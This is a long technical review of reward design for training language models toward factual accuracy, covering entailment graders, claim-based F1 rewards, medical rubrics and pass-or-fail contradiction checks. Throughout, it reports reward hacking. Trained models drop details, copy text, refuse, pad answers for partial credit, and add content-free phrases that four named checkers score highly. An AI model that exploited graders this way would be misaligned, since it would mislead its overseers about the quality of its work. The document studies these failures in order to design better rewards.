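The summaries also became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the grader's verdict had changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Copying increased only a little. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied runs of words stayed very short. The smallest model did worse and halved the length of its summaries.

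The judges still rated the shorter summaries higher for salience, probably because a one-sentence news summary can convey its main point without a place name. But a consultation note is much less useful if it omits a dose.

Many of the remaining errors resembled the Pennsylvania example. Of 39 summaries from the best model that the judges found unsupported, 28 added small details such as names, places or roles. One correctly described Kevin O'Malley as an ambassador, but the article never gave his job. The grader had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier's own knowledge may have interfered when it checked summaries against the articles.

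### What happens with newer models

These results come from models far weaker than current ones, and newer models leave less room for improvement. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) replaced the single entailment grader with two checkers that need little compute, one based on entailment and one on similarity of meaning. The researchers generated pairs of nearly identical summaries, kept the pairs in which both checkers scored the same summary higher, and trained on them with DPO. They had also tried using the checkers' scores directly as rewards, but models often lost the ability to summarise unless both the model and the checker were large.

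On XSum, a separate factuality score rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, an older summarisation model, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini rated the new summaries better overall than the originals in only 42% of cases for Llama and 39% for DeepSeek. Its explanations suggest that the originals won because they had more detail.

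Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied longer answers based on retrieved passages. Their starting reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. Copying raises this share because a copied sentence is almost always supported. In one human-labeled collection, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

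They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model from Alibaba, with this reward, both alone and with two common safeguards. In the results, an "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
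| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the support reward alone, the model wrote very short answers that were mostly copied text, and its score for including the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The drift penalty prevented extra copying, but answers still became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues saw the same reduction with a similar penalty. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions.

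Copying is not untruthful, and Pham and colleagues accept that the plain reward suits applications that need quotation. They object that this reward doesn't make the model's own sentences more reliable. In their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, a sentence earns credit only if it is mostly not copied, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group of answers. Ordinary GRPO instead gives every sentence its answer's advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as a well-supported original sentence in the same answer.

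Across four models and five question sets, this cut the share of unsupported self-written sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Human judges confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. A serious drawback is that declining to answer earns no reward, so the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer.

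*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the check on the whole answer but rewards writing quality only if the grader finds nothing unsupported, so good prose can't make up for an invented claim. Training a small Qwen model with a faithfulness reward alone reduced the share of summaries with unsupported content from 7.3% to 0.7%, but also lowered its score on difficult general requests from 11.2 to 5.3. With the conditional reward, 1.1% of summaries had unsupported content and the score was 12.4. Averaging the two rewards gave 3.7% and 5.6. The conditional version also used a different schedule of training examples, so the condition may not explain the whole difference. The same grader supplied the reward and measured the unsupported content.

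### Rewarding coverage of the source

A more direct way to prevent lost content is to check entailment in both directions. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes on conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracts the clinical claims from each conversation once and stores them. During training it also extracts the claims from each new note, and the grader computes:

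- precision = the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails
- recall = the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails
- reward = 10 × F1

This reward gives 10 to the first of the three summaries of the Wildes source. The second gets 5 because the source supports one of its two claims and it covers one of the source's two claims. The third gets 0 because it has no recall, despite perfect precision. Under plain entailment, the third scored the same as the first and higher than the second.

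Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 conversations. On the held-out conversations, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. On a second collection, which they had not used in training, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and recall from 0.65 to 0.70. So the model became more faithful without leaving out more, although its notes still missed about 30% of the listed claims. When GPT-5 compared notes from the second collection, it chose the trained model's more often for completeness and brevity. For factuality, it chose the two models' notes about equally often, although Jhaveri and colleagues claim in their abstract that it preferred the trained model's there too.

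In one variant, any note with an F1 below 0.6 got a reward of zero. The model reached nearly the same F1 after two passes through the data instead of three. However, it learns nothing from a conversation if all three notes in the group fall below the threshold, which would happen more often with a weaker starting model.

Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, used the same pair of rewards to train Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on Thai consultations. Recall rose from 38.4% to 61.4%, while precision fell from 84.7% to 83.5%. A reward based on ROUGE lowered recall to 33.9%. They then added rewards for listing the facts of the consultation and ranking them by clinical importance before writing the note. Precision rose by 2.3 points, but recall of the most important facts barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.2%. They acknowledge that their main measures also served as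 rewards.

F1 against a source doesn't reward condensing, so a note that repeats the whole conversation gets perfect precision and recall. GPT-5 rated the trained notes better on brevity, which suggests that Jhaveri and colleagues' model didn't exploit this flaw, but longer training might change that. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history, addresses the problem directly. A second model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary, the grader scores the reconstruction's precision and recall, and the reward subtracts a penalty for length.

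Rewarding content without checking consistency can also increase contradictions. *MaxIM* (2026) studied summaries that a model updates as new text arrives. Removing the consistency term raised the contradiction rate on a collection of chatbot conversations from 4.3% to 6.5%.

### Raising the score with empty phrases

All of these rewards depend on a checker that can tell whether one text supports another. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers by adding text with no factual content to summaries. One addition was the phrase "the document discusses", which they found by looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. The other was a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document.

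Four of the six checkers were easy to fool: SummaC-Conv, which is based on entailment, and three models trained to compare texts, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. On their own, the phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting the summaries' actual errors did. Ramprasad and Wallace also picked out some striking cases:

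| Checker | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

GRPO magnifies even a 0.1 increase in score because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers are equally accurate and one ends with such a phrase, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it would the only correct answer in a group of four, however small the difference in score.

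Ramprasad and Wallace showed that the weakness exists by editing finished summaries, but they did not train a model, so they did not show that a model would learn to exploit it in training. Training can reinforce such a phrase only if the model sometimes produces it. The closest evidence that this happens is the empty sentences that Pham and colleagues observed when they used a larger checker in the MiniCheck family as the reward. Pham and colleagues' test against the question alone would probably remove many such phrases. Ye and colleagues used SummaC-Conv but faced less risk, because they scored pairs of very similar summaries in advance and required a second checker to agree.

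The fifth checker, QuestEval, generates and answers questions, and its scores barely changed even when people corrected real errors. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt. The phrases hardly affected its scores, and it reliably scored corrected summaries higher. A general language model therefore seems the safest choice of grader, although this one relied partly on its own knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain false statements, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries of unaltered documents. This is the Pennsylvania error again, and a model trained with such a grader could learn to fill gaps in a source with claims the grader already treats as true.

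## Grading by a list of criteria

Most medical and scientific questions come without a source text. A good answer must be correct, cover what matters, suit the person asking and avoid dangerous advice. Advocates of rubrics argue that an expert can write down what any good answer to a particular question must contain, even when many different answers would be acceptable. The expert's list also provides a record of the facts that belong in the answer, which claim-by-claim graders lack.

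The idea of grading by a rubric, or list of criteria, comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that give one overall judgment, rubrics that score several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and "atomic" rubrics that reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Advocates of atomic rubrics expect a grader to answer small questions more reliably than it rates overall quality.

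This is plausible, but graders get small questions wrong too. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders giving high marks on a criterion when the answer lacked the required information. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared several graders' marks with people's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.81 on general requests and 0.77 on expert science questions.

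### The weighted sum

Each criterion carries points, which are positive for content the answer should have and negative for content it should avoid. The usual reward is

reward = total points of the criteria the answer meets ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose someone asks what to do about another person's chest pain. The rubric below is invented but partly based on an example in Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*.

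| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services at once | +10 |
| Lists warning signs, such as breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm or jaw | +5 |
| Says the person should stop and rest | +3 |
| Explains that a heart attack is one of several possible causes | +2 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20. Four answers would score as follows:

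| Answer | Points | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services and have the person rest | 10 + 3 | 0.65 | +0.52 |
| Covers warning signs, rest and causes, but advises waiting an hour before calling | 5 + 3 + 2 − 8 | 0.10 | −0.83 |
| Meets all four positive criteria, then adds that a normal pulse rules out a heart attack | 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 | 1.00 | +1.38 |
| Says only that chest pain can be serious | 0 | 0.00 | −1.07 |

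The negative criterion greatly lowers the second answer's score, which would otherwise be 0.50. The third answer contains a dangerous falsehood but still gets full marks because no criterion covers the pulse. GRPO would reinforce it more strongly than any other answer in the group.

Negative criteria are easy to get wrong. In an example by Ahmadi and colleagues, the criterion "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" is worth −2 points. Their method adds the points of every criterion an answer satisfies, so a safe answer would lose two points if the criterion were applied literally.

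Another problem is that a harmful answer scores no worse than an empty one if the training reward raises negative totals to 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. Out of a possible 25 points, the answer earned 7 for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for never saying to call for help. Its score was therefore −0.12, which the paper's scoring rule raises to 0.

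### Truth only where a criterion asks for it

A rubric with only positive criteria measures a weighted form of recall, which is why *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) favours rubrics over claim-by-claim checks. But like recall, such a rubric does not penalise errors, and negative criteria cover only the errors their author thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so another factual error in the same answer does not lower the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the reward weight in the collections it examined was on criteria that check whether content is present, and little was on criteria that check whether it is correct.

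In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) scored Google's AI-written search summaries on about 3,500 health questions, using physicians' rubrics and also checking statements against the pages they cited. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. A summary's accuracy score on the rubrics was unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a good rubric score is evidently a poor guide to how well the rest of an answer holds up when checked.

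An obvious fix is to add a criterion that forbids any factual error. To apply it, the grader has to check the whole answer at once, usually from memory, and rubrics were supposed to replace large judgments of this kind. Gunjal and colleagues included such a criterion in a set of four general criteria that they applied to every question, but training on this set worked less well than training on criteria written for each question.

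### Adding up the marks or forming one score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which concern common mistakes, have a weight of 0.9 and count as met when the answer avoids the mistake. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

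The explicit version lets anyone see why an answer scored as it did, but somebody has to choose the weights. A sum also lets several minor points make up for a missed critical one, an objection discussed in the next section. With the implicit version, the grader might lower its rating because of the false statement about the pulse, but length or confident prose might also affect the rating, and a single number would not show which of these had influenced it.

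The implicit version gave the best results overall. This doesn't fit well with the argument for small yes-or-no questions, because the grader still made one overall judgment. Having a description of a good answer to the particular question helped the grader.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues ran their main experiments on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI models turned each reference answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For comparison, they trained the same model on plain ratings from 1 to 10, and on ratings that the grader gave after comparing the model's answer with the reference.

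They tested the medical models on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Compared with training on plain ratings, the implicit rubric reward raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Rezaei and colleagues measured 34.7% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of the same model, and a 7% relative gain on that score would be about two and a half percentage points.

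The baseline behind the headline figures is a weak one, because the grader giving plain ratings never saw a reference answer, while the rubrics came from one. A smaller experiment separates the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
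| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for nearly 8 of the 12 points between the plain rating and the best rubric. Turning it into a rubric adds about 4 more, which is useful but much smaller than the headline gain. Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini, the grader used in training, also produced the HealthBench scores in the main experiments. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was smaller.

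Rubrics helped weak graders most, though unevenly. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded answers during training, the trained model scored 26.7% on HealthBench with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. When the 14-billion-parameter version was the grader, the two scores were almost identical.

The details of the rubrics mattered less than expected. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to list. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. One published pitfall criterion describes a mistake ("Does not mention the risks…") and another describes avoiding one ("must not incorrectly assume…"), yet both have a weight of −1.

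Ahmadi and colleagues used the heart-related part of the same medical data to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on 500 HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. A clinician not involved in the training judged 61% of the responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe.

### How far physicians agree

HealthBench is the standard test for this kind of training, and its scores depend on the quality of its criteria. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote the criteria. There are about 48,000, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria they used describe content to avoid.

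*GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no reason for ranking one point above another, and derives its criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines make the reasons easier to trace, but they don't settle whether a particular answer meets a criterion, and physicians often disagree about that.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In 29,511 cases, at least two physicians had marked the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of those cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

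Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing information matters more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. So physicians can agree on whether an answer handles medical uncertainty properly, but find it harder to agree when they don't know enough about the patient.

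These disagreements limit how closely a grader can be expected to agree with physicians. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 examples with a version of F1 that counts "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a grader as another physician, and a higher score would be hard to interpret. The judgments that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed cover only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, most of them about what an answer ought to do. Physicians may agree more easily on whether an answer states a specific fact.

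Physicians also leave out much of what other physicians put in rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese collection of cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven leading AI models met between 39.6% and 52.1%, but a different grader marked them, so the comparison is rough. The higher scores also don't show that the models are better doctors, because a 30-item rubric rewards thorough written answers, which busy physicians rarely write.

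### Experts, models and the web

Physicians' time is expensive, and training needs thousands of rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written by a model worked as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer, but were clearly worse when it didn't. Rezaei and colleagues found that models trained on human-written rubrics scored higher than those trained on rubrics by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, by 61.0 to 58.8 on general requests and 39.2 to 37.1 on expert questions. Their tests also used human-written rubrics, which may have favoured the models trained on them.

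*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tested whether rubrics written by clinicians and by a model rank the same answers alike. In early experiments, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics correlated at 0.47 to 0.57, while rankings from a clinician's and a model's rubrics correlated at 0.34 to 0.44. In later experiments, agreement between clinicians and the model (0.42 to 0.46) was at least as high as agreement between clinicians (0.38 to 0.43). Much of that change came from clinicians agreeing less with one another.

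A model that writes a rubric from memory can also put its own mistakes into the criteria. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, addressed this for models that search the web and write long reports. Before training, a program searches for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the rubric from them. The researchers compared this with two simpler rewards over 500 steps of training:

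| Reward | Scientific literature | HealthBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 54.7 |
| One general prompt for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Rubrics from web search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 56.7 |

All the training questions in this comparison were about scientific literature, and all three rewards improved performance on that kind of question. The web-based rubrics were the only ones that didn't lower the HealthBench score. Their average lead over rubrics written from memory was about one point, so the evidence that searching helps is encouraging but weak.

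### Criteria that change during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a model will do during training, so Shao and colleagues keep adding criteria. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the whole group of answers, along with the search results behind them, and proposes positive criteria for strengths the rubric doesn't cover and negative ones for bad habits. One such habit was copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The program then drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

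Dropping these criteria does no harm at that step, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group. But this also drops any criterion that every answer fails, even if it describes a serious error that the model could later learn to avoid. The original web-based criteria stay throughout, which limits the harm. Adding criteria this way improved the average score by up to two points over the fixed web-based rubrics.

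Rezaei and colleagues find new criteria by comparing pairs of answers, one from the model in training and the other from an earlier version of it. o3-mini lists the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into criteria. Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. If one answer also says the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, the rubric gives the first no extra credit and the second no penalty. Comparing the two answers reveals both differences.

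Adding these criteria to human-written rubrics raised scores from 61.0 to 63.2 on general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert questions. The most striking result was on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
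| Human-written rubrics with added criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% |

After the correction for length, the fixed rubrics show no gain, and the added criteria show a gain of about two points. Most of the raw improvement seems to come from longer answers, which have more chances to meet positive criteria. A later section covers how models game rubrics and what prevents it.

### Comparing answers in pairs

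Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and write a new rubric for every pair of answers. A fixed set of written principles tells the grader what good criteria look like and which faults it must never excuse. The grader first lists the differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria about them, and then gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). A program computes the score:

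score = sum of (weight × v) ÷ sum of the weights

Comparing every pair of answers in a group of 16 would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer at random and compare the other 15 with it. They add a separate reward for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

The argument for pairs is that a grader can often tell which of two explanations is clearer without knowing whether either deserves a 6 or a 7. On four collections of answer pairs with known preferences, the pairwise version chose the preferred answer 89.4% of the time on average. A version that scored each answer separately managed 86.1%. Jia and colleagues then used both as training rewards, alongside a conventional reward model that gives each answer a single number:

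| Reward | Following many instructions (IFScale) | Judging texts (JudgeMark-v2) | Short factual questions (Chinese SimpleQA) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 54.8 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Rubric, answers scored separately | 56.2 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Rubric, answers compared in pairs | 59.0 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Pairwise rubrics clearly helped with instructions and judgment, but the score on factual questions hardly changed. This is to be expected, because criteria based on differences between two answers can't catch an error that both share. If two answers about chest pain both say that a normal pulse rules out a heart attack, a grader comparing them has no reason to write a criterion about that claim. Rezaei and colleagues' method has the same gap, since they instruct o3-mini not to use its own knowledge when it proposes criteria.

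## One pass-or-fail mark for the whole answer

Claim-by-claim scores and rubrics both give partial credit, and some researchers argue that models learn to exploit it. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims and the evidence supports 27 of them, so its precision is 0.90. Adding ten claims that nobody would dispute raises precision to 0.925, although all three errors remain. With a single pass-or-fail mark, the answer gets 1 if the grader finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise, so padding can't make up for an error.

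*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a 2026 conference paper, turns this idea into a training method called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR. The researchers report that models can exploit a reward based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim fact-checker, by making fewer claims or more generic ones. They argue that binary RAR is much harder to exploit.

### One check for contradictions

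The researchers took requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and used GPT-4.1 to keep those that call for checkable facts. The reward then works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches Google for each request and stores up to ten relevant web pages. It discards requests with fewer than three reliable pages.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request.
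3. For each answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the stored pages.
4. A grader, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the passages and the whole answer. It gives 0 if it finds a clear contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 if it doesn't.

The researchers tell the grader to ignore omissions and to accept information that the passages don't mention. During training, they also subtract the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, multiplied by a weight β.

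Checking for contradictions is much more lenient than checking for support, because most claims VeriScore counts as unsupported are inconclusive, not contradicted. This leniency makes a single mark workable, because few long answers would pass if every claim needed support. But it also lets an invented detail pass whenever the stored pages don't mention it, which is most likely for obscure subjects.

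### Fewer errors, with most of the detail intact

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with each reward. They measured unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about other, often obscure subjects. They also counted wrong answers to short factual questions and ran ten general tests, including AlpacaEval.

| Model and reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
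|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For the larger model, binary RAR reduced unsupported claims in long answers by 39.3% in relative terms, only three percentage points better than the VeriScore reward. The difference in general quality was much larger. The AlpacaEval score fell by about 1.5% with binary RAR and 23% with VeriScore, even though the researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to limit the damage and let binary RAR run for about 2,000.

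The VeriScore reward here seems to use only the share of supported claims and to omit the comparison with a reference answer, which Chen and colleagues added to protect quality. Binary RAR might have had a smaller lead over a reward that included that comparison.

The model wrote shorter biographies, with about 16 fewer unsupported claims in each on average. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

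On short questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the 8B model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers subjects of varying fame. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of the total, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA's difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it did slightly better than before training, so the drop in correct answers came from abstaining rather than from lost knowledge.

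Binary RAR differs from the VeriScore reward in two ways: it gives the whole answer one mark instead of scoring the share of claims that are supported, and it is based on contradictions instead of support. The researchers tried to separate these effects with two variants. The first, which gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5, still lowered quality. In the second, the same grader rated answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the grader favoured. Neither variant isolates the effect of partial credit. The first lets an answer pass with half of its claims unsupported, and the second measures how confident the grader is that there are no errors, not how much of the answer is right.

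### Why the reward favours saying less

A longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with n claims has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of being free of errors. The table also gives the figures for claims that are 99% likely to be true.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of no errors, 95% claims | Chance of no errors, 99% claims |
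|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

Expected precision stays at 0.95 or 0.99 whatever the length. But under a pass-or-fail mark, every claim that is less than certain lowers the expected reward, so the reward alone favours the shortest possible answer. Short answers keep this advantage even though long answers pass more often in practice than the table suggests, because errors tend to cluster (a model that confuses two people will get many facts wrong at once) and a contradiction check misses many false claims.

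The same calculation helps explain why the model cut errors instead of facts. Removing a claim with a 50% chance of being right doubles the chance of passing, while removing one with a 99% chance raises it by only about 1%. Because the drift penalty discourages large changes, the model does best to drop the claims least likely to be right and keep the rest.

Without that penalty, the rule for short questions would teach the model never to answer, because "I don't know" always earns 1, while an answer the model is 99% sure of earns 0.99 on average. The problem appeared in practice with long answers, which became brief and uninformative when β was 0.001, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell. The model kept the detail when β was 0.003. *From Refuse to Richness* reports a similar collapse within a few steps in early runs that rewarded only factual support. The researchers then added a fixed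 penalty for any answer too short to judge.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* offers a theoretical reason to expect detail to survive: the reward makes answers with errors less likely but leaves the distribution of error-free answers unchanged. This follows from the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against drift:

new probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the base model × e^(reward/β)

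All passing answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a detailed passing answer was twice as likely as a vague one before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A graded reward would change that ratio if the two answers scored differently. With β at 0.003, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by about 300 trillion.

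This is a real advantage, but it doesn't keep answers from getting shorter. Suppose the base model writes 5-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. Then 68% of the answers that pass are short. If each claim has only a 70% chance of being true, over 99% are short. The formula also describes an ideal end point that training may not reach. It predicts almost the same result for both values of β, because failing answers almost disappear in either case, yet the experiments gave very different results. The drift penalty must be well tuned to stop models from cheating with vaguer or shorter answers, so the claim in the researchers' plain-language summary that models can't cheat this way is too strong.

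Vague statements also pass because there is so little in them to contradict. Of the four invented biographies of Leon Wildes, the short, vague and off-subject ones all get 1, and the long one with three errors gets 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the long one. Plain precision ranks the four in the same way and gives exactly the same advantages. The two rewards differ only when a group contains answers with different shares of errors. (A later section covers vagueness in detail.)

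### The dispute over partial credit

The clearest report of a model collecting points comes from *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which introduces a training method called Dr. SCI. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100,000 open-ended science questions with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted rubric reward. After 100 training steps, its average answer was over 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 6,300 for a model trained on questions with checkable answers. The researchers call this "partial-credit gaming" because the model picked up points on many criteria instead of taking the steps needed to solve the problem.

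However, their pass-or-fail reward did even worse:

| Reward | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5 |
| Pass or fail against a reference answer | 42.7 |
| Weighted rubric | 48.7 |
| Weighted rubric with a large weight on the final answer | 50.8 |

In an early run, the pass-or-fail grader accepted answers that consisted of a meaningless placeholder, and the model soon wrote little else. Better instructions fixed this, but the grader still made serious errors. It had to decide whether a free-form answer matched a reference, so this result is better evidence about unreliable graders than about a check for contradictions.

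The Dr. SCI reward keeps partial credit but adds a separate check of the final answer with a weight of 4, compared with 1 for an essential criterion. The other criteria can still outweigh this check, which the researchers describe as dominant. In their sample rubric, on the ancestral traits of archosaurs, the other 14 criteria have a total weight of 11. If an avoided mistake counts as a criterion met, an answer with the wrong conclusion could still score 11/15, or 0.73. The researchers mention an optional rule that generally keeps such answers below 0.5.

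Pass-or-fail marks have better support in research on following instructions. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards based on the same kind of rubric. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to an overall score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met led to 53.6, and mixing the two equally led to 55.7. The researchers suggest that the strict reward encourages complete answers, which the tests also measure, and that errors in grading individual criteria may add noise to the share.

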